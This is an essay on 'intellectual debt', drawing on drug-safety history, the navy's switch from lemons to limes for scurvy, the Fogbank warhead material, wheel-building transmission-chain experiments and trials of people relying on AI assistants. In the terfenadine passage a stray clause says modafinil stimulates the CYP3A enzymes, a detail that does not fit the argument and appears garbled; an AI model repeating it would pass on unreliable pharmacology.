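Nobody appears to have compared how often approved drugs with and without a known mechanism cause serious harm, but the data for a first attempt exist. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a free database that records the mechanisms of drugs and lists 224 withdrawn ones.

Withdrawals alone would probably be too rare to show clearly whether unexplained drugs are riskier. Suppose companies eventually withdraw 5% of explained drugs and 10% of unexplained ones. With only 13 unexplained drugs, there would be a 25% chance of seeing no withdrawals among them, compared with 51% if their withdrawal rate were also 5%. Even with the 91 drugs from the later count, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect the doubled risk only slightly more than half the time.

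Serious warnings would be a better measure because they are more common. Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They reported in 2017 that 71 of them, or 32%, had later led to a withdrawal, a prominent new warning on the label or a public safety notice. Only three drugs were withdrawn. The study did not sort the drugs by whether anyone could explain how they worked, but another researcher could sort them that way.

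A fair comparison would use what scientists knew about each drug when the regulator approved it. Explanations often arrive years later, and a scandal can prompt the research that finds them, so a dangerous drug may look well explained today. The comparison would also have to account for the illnesses being treated. Unexplained drugs may be more common for poorly understood illnesses, whose patients may be at higher risk anyway.

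Thalidomide caused the most famous disaster involving an unexplained drug. A West German company sold it from 1957 as a sedative, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in 1961. In 2010, Japanese researchers identified the protein it binds to. An explanation in 1957 might have prevented those defects, but so might adequate tests on pregnant animals, which the company had not done.

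Knowing how a drug helps often does little to protect patients, because the drug can cause harm through a different mechanism. Pharmacologists knew that terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, blocked histamine, but only later learned that it could also disturb the heartbeat. The liver's CYP3A enzymes, which modafinil stimulates, normally break terfenadine down before much of it reaches the heart. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs block those enzymes, and a few patients who took them with terfenadine died. Once researchers understood this, the manufacturer could instead sell the harmless breakdown product, fexofenadine, for hay fever. It took terfenadine off the American market in 1998.

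In the same year Roche withdrew mibefradil, a blood pressure drug, after about a year on sale. It could interact dangerously with more than 25 other medicines, too many for doctors to manage with warnings on a label. Mibefradil illustrates Zittrain's worry about the growing number of drug pairs that might interact, although pharmacologists had a good idea of how it lowered blood pressure and interfered with other drugs.

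Hospital records also suggest that understanding a drug does not make it safe. Daniel Budnitz and colleagues at the CDC, the American public health agency, studied emergency admissions for drug reactions among people aged 65 or over from 2007 to 2009. Warfarin, which prevents clots by interfering with vitamin K, was involved in a third of them, and insulin in 14%. Both drugs are well understood, but they cause many admissions because many older people take them and because a helpful dose is close to a dangerous one. These figures therefore can't show whether unexplained drugs are riskier per user.

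A missing explanation can also harm patients by keeping a good drug from them. Metformin, now a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, was on sale in Britain from 1958. A related drug, phenformin, caused a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and American regulators removed it in 1977. The FDA did not approve metformin until the end of 1994. If pharmacologists had understood both drugs better, they might have shown sooner that metformin was much less likely to cause the acid build-up. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* still uses metformin as an example of a drug whose workings are unclear.

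### What stands in for an explanation

The FDA does not require a drug to have a known mechanism, and it has approved many without one. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* groups the faults that the agency found in applications between 2000 and 2012 under effectiveness, safety, manufacturing and labelling. It has no separate category for a missing mechanism, though not knowing the mechanism could presumably add to doubts about safety. In 2025 the agency sent 19 letters declining to approve a total of 18 new drugs, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*.

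Clinical trials partly substitute for an explanation of how a new drug works by exposing people to it in stages. A company typically gives the drug to 20 to 100 volunteers, then to as many as several hundred patients, and then to 300 to 3,000. If the drug commonly causes obvious harm, the harm should appear in a few people in a hospital before thousands take the drug at home.

This evidence can be thin. AgencyIQ's *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence* reports that 33 of the 50 new drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single main trial. Many of them treat rare diseases, so finding enough patients for a second trial could be hard. But one trial is less likely than two to include the unusual patients in whom a drug whose mechanism is unknown might behave differently.

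Dose limits can work very well without a theory of how the drug acts. Lithium has calmed mania since the Australian psychiatrist John Cade tried it in 1949, and researchers still disagree about how. Some early patients died of poisoning before doctors learned to measure lithium in the blood. Doctors now usually aim for between 0.6 and 1.0 millimoles per litre and worry when the level passes 1.5.

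Choosing the first dose of a new drug is harder. Researchers usually start well below the highest dose that was safe in animals. In 2006 a London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, started at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six men who received it suffered organ failure but survived. The developers had chosen the antibody for its known target, but human immune cells reacted to it far more strongly than the monkeys' had. Regulators have since asked companies to base first doses of such drugs on the smallest amount expected to have an effect, and to dose one person at a time. Both safeguards would help even if the theory behind the next drug were also wrong.

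After a drug is approved, doctors and patients report suspected reactions to regulators. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 in response to thalidomide. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of such reporting in 2006, and the typical study found that 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The schemes are better at detecting a strange new illness than a small rise in heart attacks, which are already common among older patients.

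Medicine can rely on these substitutes largely because its harms spread slowly and a doctor who suspects a drug can usually stop prescribing it the same day. The good record of unexplained medicines is therefore weak evidence about technologies that interact within seconds or that nobody can switch off.

### How the navy lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy, which weakens people, rots their gums and reopens old wounds, was once a leading cause of death on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest.

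Lind did not know why citrus juice cured scurvy. He thought damp air caused the disease by blocking perspiration. He also recommended boiling the juice down so that it would keep, which destroys most of its vitamin C. But the Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from the fleet. The naval hospital at Haslar, which had treated more than a thousand cases in 1780, saw hardly any by 1806.

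In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. This seemed sensible because people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, and many thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy. Limes are at least as acidic as lemons, but they contain less vitamin C, and the navy's way of preparing and storing the juice destroyed much of that.

Nobody noticed for years because steamships had made voyages shorter, and sailors usually reached fresh food before they fell ill. In 1875, George Nares took two ships towards the North Pole. His crews drank lime juice through the winter, yet scurvy broke out in the spring, especially among the men hauling sledges. About half the expedition fell ill and several men died. One party became so weak that an officer walked ahead alone to fetch help.

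An official inquiry blamed Nares for sending out the sledges without lime juice. Others concluded that the juice had never worked. By the end of the century a popular theory was that scurvy came from poisons in badly tinned meat, and Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition inspected its tins carefully. Its men got scurvy anyway, and recovered when they ate fresh seal meat. Their recovery was consistent with both the poison theory and a lack of vitamin C, because fresh meat isn't tinned and contains some of the vitamin.

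In the late nineteenth century, doctors at home found scurvy in some babies of wealthy parents, who had begun to feed them heated milk and manufactured baby foods. Heating milk kills dangerous germs, but it also destroys vitamin C. Nobody had any reason to expect that protecting babies from one disease would cause another. Each practice was reasonable by itself, and the result is a real example of the unplanned interactions that worry Zittrain.

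A lucky discovery in 1907 led to the explanation of scurvy. Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich were studying another disease in Norway when they found that guinea pigs fed only on grain developed something like scurvy. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs, like people, cannot. Scientists could now test foods quickly, and in 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used guinea pigs to show that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. In 1932 chemists identified the substance that prevents scurvy as vitamin C.

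Chick could therefore explain the navy's mistake about 14 years before anyone identified the vitamin. She needed a good test and the idea that some foods contained a substance that the body required. In the 1860s the navy had neither, and it could not easily have run a fair trial of limes because its ships no longer stayed at sea long enough for scurvy to develop. Its ignorance would have done little harm if it had kept buying lemons from the same places, but officials switched fruit because they had no reason to think the difference was important.

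The history of scurvy supports Zittrain's claim that when nobody can explain why something works, a change that looks harmless can lead to a disaster whose cause is hard to find. It gives weaker support to the claim that intellectual debts compound. The babies fell ill because two practices interacted, but the navy's mistake with limes would have hurt Nares's men even if society had used no other unexplained technology.

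### Fogbank

American officials had a similar problem more recently with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank, which had last been made in the 1980s.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the experts had retired or left, and the agency had demolished the production plant except for a small pilot facility. Officials recognised the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and look into an alternative material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency moved money away from the pilot work, and it dropped the alternative because it was confident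 it could repeat what it had done before.

In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went on solving the production problem, $23 million on the alternative, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready during the delay. That was roughly 2% of the programme's estimated $3.1 billion cost.

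An article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2009) gives the technical cause in general terms. The modern process removed an impurity that the old one had left in and that the material needed. Fogbank therefore combined two kinds of debt. The agency had forgotten some of what its staff once knew, but the people who made the original batches had never known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect copy of the old instructions might not have mentioned it.

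The NNSA rejects part of this story, denying that it lost knowledge of how to make the material. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency blames the ordinary difficulty of restarting a complicated process, made worse by retirements, and describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old. The two accounts may be closer than they look, since an agency can have a recipe without knowing which parts of it matter.

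Bad management also contributed. GAO thought the agency might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its own plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation took the same report to mean that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment by Nukewatch, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, makes the more hopeful point that the agency recovered the process once it made this a priority. Each of these groups had something at stake, because supporters of new warheads were using Fogbank to argue that the old ones could not be maintained.

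The navy preferred Fogbank to the alternative because Fogbank had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 computer models were not good enough to show that the alternative would behave in exactly the same way. Before the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, engineers could have tested a new material to see whether it worked. Afterwards, they had successful test results only for the old material, so they had to copy it exactly, including a feature that nobody had noticed. By 2007, better models had made them confident enough to develop the alternative.

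### Stories that people choose because something failed

We know about Nares's expedition and Fogbank because something went wrong. If a naval supplier had changed the fruit and the new fruit had worked, no historian would have written about it. These cases show that a missing explanation can cause harm, but not how often it does.

For example, suppose a society uses 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are unexplained, and 5% of each kind eventually fail badly. A writer looking for disasters caused by unexplained technologies will find five, enough to make such technologies look dangerous. Other writers will attribute the 45 failures among explained technologies to causes such as greed or bad management. A reader of the five stories could not tell that unexplained technologies had failed no more often than the rest.

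Choosing successes creates the opposite problem. People often cite aspirin and anaesthesia to show that medicine can do well without a correct explanation, because doctors still use them. They don't cite bloodletting, which doctors practised for about two thousand years on the basis of wrong theories and with mostly harmful results.

Investigators can also be too quick to blame a missing explanation afterwards. The original process for making Fogbank must have had many unexplained features, most of which presumably made no difference, and in 1990 nobody could have said which one to study. It is easier to say that the agency should have known about the impurity once somebody has found it.

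To find out how often the harm occurs, researchers would have to choose the technologies before knowing how they turned out. They could take every drug the FDA approved in a given decade, record from the original labels which drugs had unknown mechanisms, and count the serious warnings that followed. Downing and colleagues have already counted these warnings for 222 drugs, so researchers would mainly need to read the old labels.

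## Experiments on improving a technology without understanding it

Laboratory experiments avoid the bias in historical stories, because researchers pick the technology first and count every result. The most relevant ones use transmission chains, in which each participant inherits the previous one's solution and tries to improve it. Researchers designed these experiments to settle an argument about human evolution. Some think people make good tools because they are unusually good at working out causes. Others think tools like bows and kayaks are too complicated for anyone to work out, and that they improve because each generation copies what works and keeps any lucky changes. If the second group is right, a society can keep improving its technologies without ever understanding why they work.

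### The wheel experiment

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ (20,736) possible arrangements. The students were placed in 14 chains of five, and each student had five attempts. All but the first in each chain could see their predecessor's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds. Students earned more if their successor also did well.

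Two properties determine how fast the wheel rolls. The first is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin. A weight of mass *m* at a distance *r* from the axle adds *mr*² to this, so a weight in the outermost position adds about 33 times as much as one in the innermost. The second is the position of its centre of mass. A wheel with more weight near the top and on the downhill side gets a better start. But moving weights outwards to shift the centre of mass also increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between the two.

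The final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in the chains and 145.7 for the fifth. This improvement closed a little over 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum of about 154.

After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. They could also answer "no difference", so guessing would score about 3.3 on average. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 and the fifth averaged 4.47, so the wheels had improved without any measurable improvement in understanding. But the 95% interval for the change per generation ran from −0.34 to +0.25, so understanding could have risen by as much as a point over the four handovers.

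### Passing on a theory

In 14 further chains, students also wrote a theory of up to 340 characters for their successor. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Understanding again barely changed, although the last students in these chains did slightly better on the test than the last students in the earlier chains.

Most of the theories were poor. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six received a theory that covered both properties. Another 15 received a theory about inertia alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received nothing relevant.

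The partial theories narrowed what people tried. Students who had read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood inertia better than students with no inherited theory, but the centre of mass less well. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex says that people with partial theories "get stuck with a partially correct solution". There were only two properties to learn about, so the gain on one roughly cancelled the loss on the other. If a technology depends on 20 properties, a theory about one of them could distract people from the other 19.

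A half-right explanation may discourage people from looking further, so a society has reason to be careful about how it explains technologies it already uses. But the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a correct explanation, because only six people inherited one.

### When there is nothing to understand

People who do badly on a test of understanding may still have useful hunches. Olivier Morin, then at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the wheel experiment but told Scientific American that "learners do not tinker at random". The Lille data support him, since students tended to keep the wheel balanced or put its centre of mass in the upper right, which helps it accelerate.

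To find out how much such hunches contribute, researchers need a task in which hunches are useless. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex created one in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. They ran two online experiments with 450 people each, divided into 30 chains of five people in each of three conditions. In one condition, people adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. In another, they adjusted four sliders without knowing that the sliders stood for a wheel, although each arrangement earned what it would have earned on the wheel. In the third, the computer had shuffled the payments at random among the arrangements, so there was no pattern to learn, but an arrangement earned the same amount every time anyone in that chain used it.

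Payments rose from one generation to the next in all three conditions:

| Average gain per generation, in pence per attempt | Wheel | Sliders with the wheel's payments | Sliders with shuffled payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.29 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Random trial and selection can explain the improvement with shuffled payments. If people try arrangements at random, the best of five attempts will on average beat five-sixths of all arrangements, and the best of 25 will beat about 96%. A chain therefore improves as long as people recognise a good result and keep it. Real chains are less efficient because people see only two earlier arrangements and often replace a good one with something worse.

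Having a pattern to learn did help. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel's payments earned about 11 pence more per attempt, out of a maximum of 40, than people with shuffled payments. Some of this was luck, because people like symmetrical patterns and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. The benefit of having a pattern fell to about 4 pence and came mainly from the first three generations. After that, people were looking for improvements close to arrangements in which the wheel did not roll, and their rough idea of the pattern was not precise enough to avoid those arrangements.

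Saral and colleagues expected the chains with a pattern to increase their lead with each generation, but the gap did not reliably widen in either experiment. People who watched a wheel also had no reliable advantage over those who adjusted abstract sliders.

These results are good evidence that selection can replace understanding, but the task made selection easy. People learned the result of each attempt immediately, a failure cost them a few pence, and an arrangement that worked once always worked again. A reliabilist could reasonably trust an inherited wheel on the same track. People who run a power grid have much less freedom to experiment, and the grid's behaviour may change over time.

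### Studies in which understanding grew

A team in Lyon suspected that the Lille test had hidden some of what the students learned. "No difference" was always the wrong answer, but students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time. The team recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that it built a copy of the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reported that understanding rose along with speed, contradicting the Lille result.

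The team's criticism is plausible, though every generation in Lille had the misleading answer available. That answer could have made a rise in understanding harder to detect, but its presence doesn't prove that understanding rose.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran another version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the comparison test had no clear relationship with speed, but people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Theory quality, scored from 0 to 4, rose by about 0.39 per generation over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the comparison test was flawed, because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

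Högberg and colleagues may be right about the test, but their own measure has a different weakness. Each person read the previous person's theory before writing a new one, so people could improve a theory by copying it and adding a phrase, much as they improved the wheel. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation, since those participants knew nobody would read what they wrote.

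People may also use their understanding to repair the information they inherit. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Performance and understanding still rose over the generations, and solutions became more alike. The researchers infer that participants reconstructed the missing information by reasoning about how the system worked. This is encouraging for anyone restoring a forgotten technology, but the participants still had the same system as their predecessors and could test their guesses on it.

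The disagreement is partly about how complicated a technology is. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to make baskets and concluded that causal reasoning was important to their success. They thought someone who found a simple tool could often work out how to make it, but that this became increasingly unlikely as tools became harder to understand. Boyd, who worked on the Lille experiment, told Scientific American about an earlier study in which people built virtual totem poles using tools they first had to make with other tools. People who could learn from others had an advantage over people who worked alone, and it grew as the task became more complicated. The study compared learning from others with working alone, so it does not show that explanations become useless as technologies grow more complicated.

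### Bow makers in Tanzania

The Hadza of Tanzania hunt for food with bows they make themselves. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood, who interviewed skilled Hadza bow makers. The researchers compared what the makers believed about the trade-offs in a bow's design with what engineers have measured. Such trade-offs are easy to miss. For example, a change to the string that makes the arrow faster may also make the bow vibrate more and leave it worse overall.

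The makers of the bows and arrows understood some of the trade-offs but not others. In GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Boyd concludes that complex technologies can evolve with "only partial causal understanding". Harris adds that the makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of certain key aspects of the weapons.

This claim is weaker than the Lille paper's title, and probably safer. But interviews can miss knowledge that a craftsman uses but cannot put into words. They also show what today's makers know, which may be more or less than the bow's developers knew.

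### Manioc and changed conditions

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a starchy root that can release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, leave the pulp to stand for days and then bake it, but they cannot explain what each step does. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough poison could remain to cause serious illness after years of eating it. A clever cook who dropped the steps that seemed pointless might slowly poison her family without suspecting the manioc. Henrich concludes that she is safer copying the whole recipe.

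A recipe can work for people who don't understand it, as long as they can follow every step. In Zaire in the 1980s, a new road made it profitable to sell manioc in the capital, and some families cut the time they soaked the roots from about three days to one. Researchers linked the change to outbreaks of konzo, a disease that permanently weakens or paralyses the legs. Poverty would have pushed families to save time even if they had known the reasons for the recipe, but without those reasons they could not tell which steps were safe to shorten.

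In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) raise a general objection to Henrich and Derex. A copied technique works while conditions stay the same, but anyone who has to change it needs to know why it worked. They imagine an apprentice watching adults wrap sinew around an arrow below its stone tip. The sinew seems to hold the tip on, but its main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting. When the apprentice moves somewhere without sinew, she uses a copper ring instead. It holds the tip firmly, but the shaft splits on its first impact. If she had known what the sinew was for, she could have used a cloth wrapping. The British navy made a similar mistake when it replaced lemons with limes.

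They also point out that reasons help people choose between techniques that are too risky to test. The only real test of a knot that holds a canoe is a storm, and a village may not be able to spare the canoes that bad knots would lose. But a villager who can explain why her knot resists the pull of the tide gives the others a reason to adopt it before a storm.

The arrow example is less decisive than it looks because the apprentice has a wrong explanation rather than none. With no theory, she might have looked for the material most like sinew and chosen the cloth. She could also try something else after the first arrow broke. Trial and error is a reasonable way to adapt when failure means losing one arrow, but not when failure takes years to appear, as with manioc, or destroys something people cannot replace.

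### The missing experiment

None of these wheel experiments tested the objection directly, because the task stayed the same throughout each chain. Saral and colleagues reversed the goal in their second experiment, but they recruited new people for it, so nobody had to adapt an inherited solution. Their results still suggest that an inherited recipe could fail badly. On a scale from 1 (closest to the axle) to 12, the best positions for the top, right, bottom and left weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1 in the first experiment, and 11, 6, 12 and 8 in the second. Someone who inherited the first arrangement and then faced the second task would have to move every weight outwards. If she knew about inertia, she could work this out immediately, but otherwise she would have to discover it by trial and error.

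Older research on individuals suggests that skill without understanding transfers poorly. In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to run an imaginary sugar factory by choosing how many workers to employ. Each period's output, in thousands of tons, was twice the number of workers in hundreds, minus the previous period's output, plus or minus a small random amount. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but not at answering questions about it. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey reported in 1995 that people's skill at this task was largely limited to situations in which they had already succeeded.

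People may also learn less from failure than they could. In *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology*, Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022) had people design virtual arrowheads. In the second round, people who could see better designs than their own scored 822 on average, and people who worked alone scored 626. People who saw only worse designs scored 638, which was not reliably better than working alone, although they studied the designs for as long as the first group. In simulations, simple programs could use the same kind of information to do better. The worse designs were only slightly worse than the participants' own, so a dramatic failure might teach people more.

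A better experiment would change the wheel in the middle of each chain. After five people had improved the ordinary wheel, the experimenters would double one of its weights and let five more continue. Participants in some chains would inherit only arrangements and speeds, those in others would also inherit their predecessors' theories, and those in a third group would receive a correct explanation written by a physicist. Further chains would start from scratch on the altered wheel, to show whether inheriting an outdated design is worse than inheriting none. The experimenters would count how many attempts each chain needed to reach 90% of the new maximum speed, and how many wheels failed to roll along the way. With 30 chains in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation between two groups.

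If the chains with a correct explanation recovered much faster, intellectual debt would have a drawback that stays hidden until conditions change. If they did not, trial and error might be enough, at least when failures do little harm. The experimenters could then repeat the test with a heavy fine for each failed wheel and only two attempts per person.

Even that experiment would not show whether the debt compounds, because it involves only one technology. To test that, the experimenters would need to link several wheels, for example by letting the speed of one set the slope of the next, and give each wheel to a different chain. They could alter one wheel in systems of two, four and eight and measure the total earnings the chains lost before recovering. Losses might be greater in larger systems even if everyone understood the wheels, so the experimenters would need to repeat the test with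 explained wheels. The results would support Zittrain's worry if doubling the number of wheels more than doubled the losses when nobody could explain the wheels, but not when everybody could.

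## Experiments on people who rely on AI answers

The students in the wheel experiments could see at once whether a change had made the wheel slower. People who take an answer from an AI system often get no such signal, so they have to notice for themselves when it is wrong and work out why. If relying on AI weakens that ability, fewer people will catch mistakes made by technologies that nobody can explain.

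Researchers have mostly studied reliance on AI answers using fractions, essays and short programs, which many people understand, so the experiments measure cognitive debt. They are indirectly relevant to intellectual debt because diagnosing an opaque system requires the same habits of checking and reasoning as these tasks.

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a beginner never gets good. A poor score on a test taken without AI does not show which has happened, or whether either has. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) points out that people who practise with AI can end up behind people who practise alone even when both groups have improved. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to know how good that person was before.

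### Learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. All the programmers then took a quiz without AI.

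According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 between Anthropic's averages. The effect size implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 7 quiz points, so the true gap might be small. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

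The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Shen and Tamkin show the debugging scores only in a chart and had not planned to analyse them separately, so this result needs to be replicated. A plausible reason for it is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

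Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
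| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, and the seven who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so programmers who already partly understood the ideas may have been more likely to ask about them.

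In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the kind of help each student got. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with a tutor version of GPT-4, or with only their notes and textbooks. The researchers gave the tutor the solution to each problem and the common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints instead of answers. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chat window than with notes and textbooks alone, and 127% higher with the tutor. All students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used the chat window scored 17% lower than those who had used only notes and textbooks.

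The tutor group did about as well in the exam as the group with books, which is why Trattner describes the tutor as largely removing the harm. But the students with the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores without gaining a detectable advantage in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what they had learned.

### Taking the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trials of 2026, three experiments on 1,222 Americans recruited online. In each, people worked through a series of problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

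| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 8 to 26 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 1 to 12 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 3 to 22 |

(The intervals follow from the published effect sizes.)

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5. The AI group therefore kept weak participants who would have been excluded from the other group. The second trial instead screened participants with a test before the practice, and the gap shrank to about 6 points.

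Adults do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so lost skill cannot explain the whole gap. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, and this difference was reliable in two of the three trials. Participants earned the same amount regardless of performance, and those who had just watched a machine solve a problem in seconds may not have seen why they should now do it by hand. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

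In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People again chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same limitation. In its logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute by themselves, compared with 3.86 for people who had not, but those who asked may have been slower to begin with.

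Longer studies suggest that the harm can last beyond a single session. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the estimate assumes that early adopters would otherwise have progressed like later ones. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises in an online tutoring system. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

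Other experiments found no harm, or some benefit. Karny and colleagues (2024) gave people AI help with a series of linked decisions. Their choices improved while they had the help, with no detectable change in skill afterwards. Buçinca and colleagues (2025) studied exercise recommendations and found that people chose better on their own after seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative than after seeing explanations of the AI's choice alone.

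### Noticing a wrong answer

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group could spot mistakes made by GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more than those who didn't. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. A current model might solve that case easily, but the experiment still shows that skilled people will sometimes accept a wrong answer to a question they could have got right by themselves.

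Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 students, academics and professional programmers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with the help of Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran on their own computers, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then secretly put faults in all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

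People found 88.5% of the faults in the program they had written alone, 80% in the one they had written with AI, and 66.9% in the one they had never seen. After adjusting for experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimate that finding each fault took 32.5 seconds in self-written code, 41.6 seconds in AI-assisted code and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code. People therefore needed an estimated 22% less time per fault in self-written code than in AI-assisted code, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 38%. The experiment is good evidence that people learn something about code they write with AI, but weaker evidence that they learn less than they would by writing it alone.

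People took almost 25 minutes to write the program alone and less than 15 with AI. They spent only half a minute longer searching for faults in the AI-assisted program, so in this experiment AI saved far more time than it added. But they missed one fault in five in that program, compared with about one in nine in the one they wrote alone, and the harm from a single missed fault in a payroll system could far outweigh the ten minutes saved.

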